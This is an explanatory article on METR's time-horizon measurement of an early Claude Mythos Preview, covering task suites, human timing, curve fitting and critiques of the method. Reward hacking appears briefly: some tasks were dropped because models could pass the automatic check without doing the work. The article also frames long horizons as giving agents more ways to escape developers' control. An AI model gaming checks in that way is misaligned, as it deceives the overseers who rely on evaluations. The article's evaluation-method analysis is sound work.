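# METR's May 2026 measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and the limit of its time-horizon method

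## METR, Claude Mythos Preview and the idea of a time horizon

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI models can do. On 8 May 2026 it published an estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, had an even chance of completing software tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours, or about two working days. METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It gave only a lower bound because it could tell that the model was near or past the limit of what those tasks can measure, but not how far past.

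### METR and the model it tested

METR (pronounced "meter") stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety nonprofit. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, the team announced its departure in September 2023 and took its present name that December. Its chief executive is Beth Barnes, a co-founder who had worked on safety research at OpenAI. METR had about 30 people in April 2026, when Kevin Roose of the New York Times visited its office for an article that also ran as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

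METR's stated purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. METR is interested in long tasks because a model that can complete a day's programming on its own has more ways to escape its developers' control than one that can only answer questions.

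Donors pay for nearly all of this work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first institutional-scale funding, which came through an initiative housed at TED. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses what it calls "significant free tokens", which are computing credits from the companies whose models it tests. Those companies also decide whether METR can test a model before release. Relying on them for access is a weaker tie than taking a fee, but it applied to Mythos, which METR tested during a limited window in March 2026, before Anthropic had announced the model.

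Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), describing it as a general-purpose model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had no plans to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the model as similar in kind to Claude Opus 4.6, the general-purpose model Anthropic had released in February.

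Two features of that release matter for METR's number. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill to the model's strength in coding and reasoning, which are the abilities that METR's tasks mostly draw on, so a high score on those tasks was no great surprise. And because of the restriction, most of the people who argued over the score in May had no way to try the model themselves. (By October 2026 Anthropic was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its vetting.)

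### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which an AI model is predicted to succeed with a given probability. METR makes this prediction by fitting a curve to the model's test results. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is always shorter.

Suppose an experienced bookkeeper needs ten minutes to check a batch of invoices, an hour to reconcile a month of bank statements and a full day to close the quarter. An office tries a new program on many jobs of each kind. The program gets nearly all the ten-minute jobs right, about half of the one-hour jobs and almost none of the day-long ones. Its 50% horizon is one hour, and its 80% horizon is between ten minutes and an hour. Neither figure depends on how long the program itself takes.

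The 16 hours in the Mythos result measure how long the tasks take a human. The most common mistake is to read them as how long the model ran, or how long it could run before going astray. METR answers "No" to this reading on its own page and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they often write code in one go and need to look fewer things up. In a note on the method's limits published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

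Because that definition specifies "serial" work, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. A thousand people could do them at the same time, so METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

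Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, a newsletter for investors, made this mistake in May 2026, for example, when it presented METR's results as AI's growing attention span and said that some systems could now stay on track for nearly an hour. The difference matters to someone deciding what to buy or delegate, because a time horizon measures how hard a job can be before the software is as likely to fail as to succeed, not how long the software can be left alone. A program that spends three days pursuing a wrong idea may have a very short time horizon.

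"Half the time" could mean that the model always succeeds at half of the tasks of that length and always fails at the others, or that it has an even chance at every such task. METR says the truth is between the two, and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again on a task it has failed will therefore sometimes help, but will often waste money.

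### Why METR measures in human time

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers compare models, usually by the percentage they get right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, describes several problems with benchmarks. Many consist of artificial problems with little economic value. Their designers often choose problems because current models fail at them, which biases any comparison with people. Kwa, West and colleagues consider the worst problem to be that benchmarks saturate ever more quickly. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it can no longer show which is better, or by how much.

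Saturation makes it hard to compare models from different years. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and its first "reasoning" model, o1, in late 2024. On a test easy enough for GPT-2 to score some points, o1 gets nearly everything right, while GPT-2 gets nothing right on a test that is hard for o1. Neither test measures how far apart the two models are, and scores on one can't be converted into scores on the other.

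Human working time provides a common scale for very different tasks, because researchers can time a person on any of them. The paper's 170 tasks include identifying which of four files is a shell script from their names, which takes three seconds, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on graphics chips, which takes eight hours. The researchers wrote 66 of the tasks, none longer than about half a minute, so that the scale could measure models from before 2023.

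Exam scores also could not explain why the best models of early 2025, which outperformed experts on most exam-style problems, could not carry out substantial projects alone or reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the plain-language post that accompanied the paper, suggests this is because agents seem to struggle less with single steps than with stringing many together. If that is right, it makes sense to measure task length. The test results supported this, as the models of the day succeeded on almost every task that took people less than 4 minutes, and on fewer than one in ten of those that took more than about 4 hours. The method depends on this steep fall, because if the success curve did not come down, there would be no crossing point to report.

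METR's time horizon compares models on one kind of work, so a 16-hour horizon in programming does not imply a 16-hour horizon in office work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR's researchers applied the same method to other kinds of work, they found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

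### The trend of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues compared 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on a common scale. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months over that period, with signs of faster growth in 2024. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, which they count as 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

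The forecast can tolerate large errors in the measured horizons. If every horizon in the paper were ten times too long, the predicted date would slip by only about 23 months, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings at seven months each. The forecast would fail if the slope changed, or if there were a gap between METR's tidy tasks and the work people are paid for. The main author's note accordingly treats the slope and the projected date as the important results, and the exact horizon of any particular model as unimportant. By the NeurIPS conference at the end of 2025, the paper had a newer leading model (OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes) and a more cautious title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

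### How the chart became famous

The caution in that title came late. In the week the chart appeared, the writer Benjamin Todd called it perhaps the most important single piece of evidence that very capable AI was near, and said that the trend, if it continued, seemed to lead to artificial general intelligence by 2028. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that people on social media were making claims about tasks in general that METR's paper did not make.

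Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* strongly criticizes the methods behind METR's time-horizon chart but acknowledges the chart's influence. It cites the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, which called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs, and a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter. METR's fundraising page, *Why donate?*, similarly calls the research central to forecasts of AI's effects. METR has an incentive to say so, but Witkin agrees that the chart is influential despite his objections to its methods.

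The chart appeals partly because its logarithmic vertical axis turns steady doubling into a straight line, which anyone can extend to a future date. AI companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips, and the chart seemed to show investors what the money was buying in hours of skilled work, a unit that needs no technical training. Roose reported that Wall Street studied the chart as closely as AI researchers did, and that companies competed to outdo one another's scores. He also thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the global stock market, but his article offers no evidence that share prices follow METR's releases. The finance podcast Odd Lots devoted an episode to the chart that same month, *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with METR's president, Chris Painter, as a guest.

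METR's staff were by then trying to temper the reaction to the graph. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, who told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into it in several ways.

### An off-the-scale result

People who followed METR's time-horizon chart expected each new model to add a dot showing whether the line was holding, bending upward or flattening out. In May 2026 METR could not place the dot for Claude Mythos Preview with any precision, because only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that Mythos was the first model to land in the range where METR considers its measurements unreliable.

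The limits of METR's task suite had been visible for months. METR had enlarged the suite in January 2026, but its progress report for February described it as "now nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). On 2 April, Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. He pointed to Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee argued that this range was too wide to tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

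Few of the people posting about Mythos a month later made that distinction. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes a weekend of commotion on X, with some users asking whether AI was now "taking off". Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* recounts, with some impatience, the forecaster Peter Wildeford's worry that Mythos had "broken" the graph. That could mean that the model has become so capable that no test can measure it, or that the test may have too few hard tasks. METR's notice supports the second explanation and doesn't rule out the first. METR responded by building longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

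How much weight the 16-hour figure deserves depends on how METR arrived at it. The relevant questions are what the tasks involved, how METR established how long they take people, how it converted passes and failures into hours, how much the result would change under a different but equally reasonable analysis, and why the scale reached its limit where it did. Readers in May 2026 also concluded that a model with a 16-hour horizon can be relied on, that progress has sped up, that companies can start handing over two-day assignments, or that attackers will soon run whole operations without human help. Each of these conclusions needs evidence that the horizon alone does not provide.

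## How METR builds its tasks and times people on them

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview on Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), a suite of 228 tasks that it introduced in January 2026. The suite combines three collections, and METR obtained the human times differently for each.

| Collection | Tasks in the original suite | Tasks in TH1.1 | Source of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | 66 | METR employees, timed on single steps |
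| Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks (HCAST) | 97 | 157 | Outside professionals, or an estimate |
| Research Engineering Bench (RE-Bench) | 7 | 5 | Fixed at eight hours |

### From a few seconds to more than a day

The SWAA tasks are single steps from a programmer's day. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, describes one that involves picking, from a few file names, the file most likely to contain a password. A person needs a few seconds for this, and GPT-2 could do it in 2019. METR includes these short tasks to measure models from before 2023, and they have almost no bearing on the result for a model as strong as Mythos.

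HCAST covers most of the range above a minute. One of its tasks is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes people nine minutes. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tasks could be small paid projects in their own right once they take about an hour.

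The RE-Bench tasks are research problems in machine learning, and METR rates them all at eight hours. In one, someone has scrambled a neural network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, and the task is to restore them without knowing how they were scrambled.

HCAST also contains the longest tasks, up to 30 hours in the original suite. One very hard task, which Rein gave as an example, uses a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that computes a short fingerprint for any file. The person has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Published attacks exist for standard MD5, but the person has to know which of them could work on the modified version and adapt it. METR has only estimates of how long most of its long tasks take, and Rein thought this was one of them.

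Every task has written instructions, a place to submit an answer and a program that scores it. METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, so neither a person nor a model has to ask anyone for background. Rein told AXRP that METR concentrates on software because the dangers that most concern it depend on software skills, AI developers put much of their effort into those skills, and a program can check the results. METR also mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. It tries to keep the tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that choosing tasks by what current models can't do may still introduce some bias.

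### What counts as one task

METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task. The same rule covers a search for a few facts in ten million words of text, because many people, or many copies of a model, could each take a part. Without this rule, anyone could create a 1,000-hour task by combining small ones, and a model could appear to have a very long time horizon without handling anything harder than a one-hour problem.

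Many of the 228 tasks also resemble one another. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes families of one to 20 similar tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), counts 79 families in TH1.1. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so the suite provides less independent evidence than 228 unrelated tasks would. METR therefore gives less weight to each task in a large family.

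### What changed in January 2026

METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. METR also revised 53 existing tasks, changing the task itself, its human time or both. Most of the revisions and removals dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that a model could easily pass by reward hacking, which means satisfying the automatic check without doing the work.

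The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The estimates also changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so growth since 2023 looked faster than previously estimated. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance variation between runs. It had no strict rule for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the originals. A time horizon therefore depends on the task suite used to measure it, and comparing a TH1.1 figure with one from 2025 is risky.

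### Whose time counts

METR calls the people it times "baseliners". For HCAST, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They get the same instructions and work in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. It pays them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times.

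Rein told AXRP that METR doesn't time people picked at random because most people never do this kind of work, so their times would be uninformative. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, saw a drawback in timing only people who can do a task. People who can multiply 67 by 34 on paper need a couple of minutes, and people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may need no longer, although far fewer people know how. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out as far as possible. A long horizon is therefore a poor guide to how rare a model's knowledge is.

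RE-Bench tasks, by contrast, had no set finishing point, because baseliners tried to get the best score they could. METR set the length of each task at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

### Why failures drop out, and how METR averages the rest

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that baseliners made 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. The HCAST times use only the successful attempts because, METR says, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The researchers had encouraged baseliners to abandon tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and some gave up on work that seemed within their ability.

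A failed attempt still contains some information. If an engineer stops after six hours, the task would have taken that engineer more than six. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Rein agreed that it could work here, but thought METR would need more attempts on each task to use it well.

Leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of the long tasks, says that METR in effect cut most baseliners off at eight hours. It gives the example of two tasks, one that takes people one to ten hours and another that takes one to a hundred. If only those who finish within eight hours count, the two tasks will get about the same human time.

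METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, multiplying them together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of times. If three people finish a task in one, three and nine hours, the product is 27, and METR would record its cube root, three hours. The ordinary average is four hours and 20 minutes because the slowest time pulls it up. Rein prefers the geometric mean because some people take several times as long as others, and he doesn't want one very slow attempt to dominate. The choice has a modest effect, as METR estimates that ordinary averages would increase the result by about 25%.

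### When nobody finishes

If METR has no usable successful run of a task by a person, it estimates how long the task takes. Its staff base the estimate on how long similar tasks took and on trial runs that people did to check the task without following the strict rules for baselines. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of TH1.1's human times come from an expert's judgment. Most of the longest tasks have estimated times. In January, METR had human baselines for only five of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more. Roughly one in five of the shorter tasks has an estimated time.

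Those five may all be RE-Bench tasks. TH1.1 contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, and the counts for the original suite also match, with six baselined tasks of at least eight hours and six baselined RE-Bench tasks. If all five are RE-Bench tasks, METR has never timed people to completion on any task it rates at more than eight hours.

Long tasks are expensive to time. METR paid its HCAST baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so one attempt at a 16-hour task would cost $800 to $1,600 before bonuses, and METR would need several attempts because many people fail. One of the paper's authors told the HCAST contributor that baselining cost more than $150,000.

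The contributor's own task shows how rough the estimates can be. Nobody completed it under test conditions, so METR's main evidence was the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor trusts the tester but dislikes the arrangement. METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one estimate must be wrong.

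There is only hearsay about how accurate the estimates are in general. Alexander Barry, who has analyzed the time-horizon model for METR, recalled someone telling him that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If an estimate of 16 hours is off by a factor of three, the task could take about five hours or 48.

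The estimates made little difference in 2025. The contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks and found almost the same trend, probably because most of those tasks were so hard that no model ever passed them. A task that every model fails adds little to the result, whether it is labeled 10 hours or 18. The contributor warned that this might change with the next year's models, and by 2026 the strongest ones had horizons in the range where the estimates are concentrated. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, similarly worried that if the long tasks' estimates are all too high or all too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

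### A newcomer's 16 hours

The baseliners are skilled but new to each task. METR therefore thinks their times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job, and suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours.

METR compared contractors with the employees who maintained its code on five problems from that code. The contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix them. At those ratios, a job that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take someone who knows the code between about 50 minutes and a little over three hours. METR also ran three AI models on the same problems, and their success rates were about what the contractors' times predicted and lower than the maintainers' times predicted.

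Five problems are too few to establish the ratio, which is probably smaller on METR's test tasks because they are designed to require little background. The baseliners are also likely to be more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the recorded times. Even so, "two working days" is a misleading way to describe 16 hours to a company that plans to use a model on software its staff know well.

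### Witkin's objection to the sample

Nathan Witkin considers the human times the weakest part of the method. He points out that METR recruited its 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional network, and he calculates that the original suite had times from about three successful attempts per task. He argues that nobody can generalize from so few people, drawn from one social circle, to software engineers as a whole. He also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more.

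The bonuses weaken the objection about pay but don't remove it, because people who don't expect to be the fastest still earn more by taking longer. According to Witkin, a baseliner who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate for each hour of the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus of the full rate for each of those hours. If the average is four hours and the rate is $100 an hour, someone who finishes fastest, in three hours, earns $900. Someone who succeeds in four hours without being the fastest earns $600, but would earn $800 by taking six.

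Witkin's other complaint is that models may have seen some of the answers. Of the 35 HCAST families in the original suite that he could check, 11 already had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. METR's researchers discussed this problem in replies to the HCAST contributor, who had tried using only fully private HCAST tasks. Only 32 of the 170 tasks were fully private, and all 32 were too hard for models older than GPT-4. A forecast based on those tasks alone put the date of a one-month horizon anywhere from early 2026 to mid-2047. The suite was too small to show whether leaked answers had distorted the trend.

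METR's note on the method's limits doesn't mention Witkin, but it discusses many of the same issues. METR concedes that it has few baselines per task and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. It defends the method by pointing out that the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. When its researchers added random errors to the human times, the results barely changed, and they argue that even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the doubling time.

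This answer defends the trend well but not the 16-hour estimate, which would be eight hours if every baseliner took twice as long as a typical engineer. Witkin rejects that distinction. In the comments under his Transformer article, he maintained that the graph is too noisy to support any conclusion beyond the well-known fact that AI is getting better at software engineering. That goes too far, because no plausible recruitment bias could make a task that takes seconds appear to take a day.

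### What happens when failures count

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted to the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) quantified several of these doubts. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty about those times when estimating the models' horizons, which widened the horizons' uncertainty ranges by 14%.

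Counting the failed human attempts had a larger effect, raising the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would turn 16 hours into roughly 20 to 24. An increase makes sense because tasks that some baseliners failed now count as longer, and a model that passes them gets credit for more work. ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another. That moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 16 hours into about 7 or 37.

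The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This supports METR's long-standing view that its trend deserves more confidence than any single model's time horizon.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias that might also change the doubling time. METR tries to match baseliners to suitable tasks, and it may have given the harder ones to stronger engineers. The human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy ones. The newest models would look less capable than they are, and progress would have been faster than the chart shows. Checking this requires data on which baseliner did which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

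## How passes and failures become a time horizon

Once every task has a human completion time, METR runs an AI model on each task several times, records which attempts pass, and fits a curve to the results. Tasks of all lengths, from seconds to a day, affect the curve and therefore the horizon.

METR first has to reduce every attempt to a pass or a failure. Many tasks have no other outcome. The rest give a score, and METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance, so an agent that almost reaches it gets no credit. When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* repeated the analysis with the raw scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon roughly doubled, to nearly two hours. According to the paper, that figure is too generous, because averaging half marks on a task is easier than matching a person half the time.

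### The formula

METR uses a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the AI model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. "ln" is the natural logarithm and "exp" is its inverse. METR already has t for every task and estimates h and b separately for each AI model. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) equals 1, and the probability is 1/2. The probability is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones.

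The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the number of expected successes for each failure:

odds of success = (h/t)^b

Using logarithms means that only the ratio of h to t matters. Doubling a task's length from one minute to two lowers the odds by the same factor as doubling it from eight hours to 16. With plain hours, an extra hour would count the same whether it was added to a one-minute task or a 20-hour one.

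The test results broadly support this choice. In the 2025 paper, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian checked the assumption by letting the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. They found that difficulty rises nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This exception mainly distorts the estimates for models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves almost coincide with the logistic one, so the finding gives little reason to doubt the Mythos figure.

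METR adapted the formula from item response theory, a set of statistical methods used in standardized testing. Those methods usually estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together, from the same answers. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so it only has to estimate the AI model's ability, which it can express in hours rather than as an abstract score. Testing a new model therefore doesn't change the horizons of the old ones. But the formula treats any two tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard for an AI, and they often aren't.

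### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^b equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1 and a sixteenth when the slope is 0.5.

In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The first is about ten times the second, so b is ln 4 divided by ln 10, or about 0.6. With h at 12 hours, the formula then gives these predictions:

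| Human time | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 4 hours | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 0.84 to 1 | 46% |
| 30 hours | 0.58 to 1 | 37% |

This curve is shallow. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by only about a third, and the predicted success rate falls by 20 percentage points between four hours and 16. A small error in the curve's height therefore causes a large error in the horizon. If the slope is right but Opus 4.6 would really pass 55% of 12-hour tasks rather than 50%, its horizon would be about 17 hours. If it would pass 45%, its horizon would be about eight and a half hours.

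Earlier models had steeper curves. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. At a slope of 0.9, the same five-point error would move the horizon by about 25% rather than 40%.

METR calculates both horizons from the same h and b, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent check on the 50% one. METR points out that a model's 80% horizon may even fall when the model gets better at hard tasks. If a new version passes more of the day-long tasks and performs the same on the short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes shallower. The curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length but may cross 80% at a shorter one.

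### Fitting the curve

METR typically makes six to eight attempts at each task. For any choice of h and b, the formula gives a probability for each pass and failure. METR chooses the pair that makes all the results together most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

The computer does this by adding up logarithms, which penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. If the curve gives a model a 50% chance at a task and the model fails, the penalty is 0.69 points. If the curve gives the model a 99.9% chance and it fails, the penalty is 6.9 points, ten times as much. Flattening the curve reduces these large penalties, so a few careless failures on easy tasks can change the estimate for tasks that take a day.

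METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6 by altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper without the failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. METR found that the same change substantially lowers the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model then closest to the limit of the task suite.

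Results on longer tasks can also make the estimated horizon a poor match for a model's performance on tasks near that length. shash42's *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% (±15 percentage points) of tasks between one and two hours long. But its estimated horizon was under an hour, because it failed every task between two and four hours long and the curve had to fall steeply enough to fit those failures.

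Another curve would weigh these results differently. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) discusses one that assumes a constant rate of failure as a task goes on. METR has also tried several others. In March 2026, it corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow.

METR gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n. A task with no similar tasks has a weight of 1, while each task in a family of 16 has a weight of one quarter, so the whole family counts as four tasks. This is a compromise between treating the 16 tasks as unrelated and treating them as one task repeated, since a model that can build a small crossword has a better chance with a larger one but may still fail. When METR dropped the weights, horizons changed by less than 10%.

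### What "50%" means across tasks

Nguyen and Fithian define the success rate for a given human time as the probability that the AI model passes a task chosen at random from all tasks with that human time, in a single attempt. The 50% horizon is the human time at which this probability is 50%. The probability accounts for chance in both which task is chosen and how the attempt goes.

For GPT-5, the choice of task mattered more, because it had mixed results (at least one pass and one failure) on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If every attempt had an even chance of passing, about 97% of those tasks would have had mixed results over six attempts.

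The pattern holds well beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian looked at every combination of AI model and task in METR's data and found that the attempts were all passes or all failures in 83% of cases. If the logistic curve gave the right probabilities and each attempt were independent of the others, they would expect about 60%. (That figure is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model.)

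Something other than length must therefore affect which tasks a model can do. Some of the hardest tasks for their length require the agent to work out a hidden mathematical function while limiting its requests for information about it. The 2025 paper found that agents generally struggle when they have no easy way to check their work. A person with the right experience may finish such a task in an hour, so its human time is recorded as an hour, but the models of that period still failed it.

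A horizon can grow because tasks move from one group to the other. METR lists six publicly available tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always pass. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three of them, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. It passed more than 80% of its attempts at two others and failed every attempt at the sixth. Its progress on these tasks seems to come more from learning to do a few of them than from a general rise in its chance of passing.

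For someone with a 12-hour job to delegate, the 50% figure therefore reflects uncertainty about whether Opus 4.6 can do that particular job. Opus 4.6 may succeed every time or never, and they can't tell which from how long the job takes a human. They would often learn more about the job from a single trial run than from the time horizon.

### The confidence interval

The same pattern limits how much METR can learn from repeated attempts. If a model has passed a task five times, a sixth pass adds almost nothing, so the precision of a horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks are in the suite. METR's method for calculating the 95% confidence interval, called a hierarchical bootstrap, takes this into account. It creates thousands of imaginary test suites from the real one:

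1. Draw 79 task families at random from the 79 in the suite, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some families come up more than once, and on average about 29 don't come up at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each chosen task, draw from the model's attempts in the same way.
4. Recalculate the family weights, fit the curve again and record the horizon.
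5. Repeat this many times (10,000 in the 2025 paper), then discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the horizons. The interval is the range that remains.

For Opus 4.5, this originally gave an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR researcher wrote in a note on the method's limits that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Historically, the intervals had run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, but they widened as models approached the upper end of the task suite.

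The intervals also became lopsided. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the lower end was less than half the estimate and the upper end more than five times it. Many tasks are shorter than 12 hours, and they limit how low the horizon can plausibly be. Few are longer, so if a draw leaves out the families that Opus 4.6 fails, little remains to bring the curve down. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve into a range where METR has no results.

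The interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR included and in how the model's attempts went. METR thinks the mix of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the enlarged suite that January, the new horizons generally fell within the old intervals. This is some evidence that the intervals are reliable, but it is a fairly weak test because the two suites share most of their tasks.

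Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. The average correlation was about 0.73 in the 2025 paper, so an unusually easy suite would raise all their horizons together. Even so, METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

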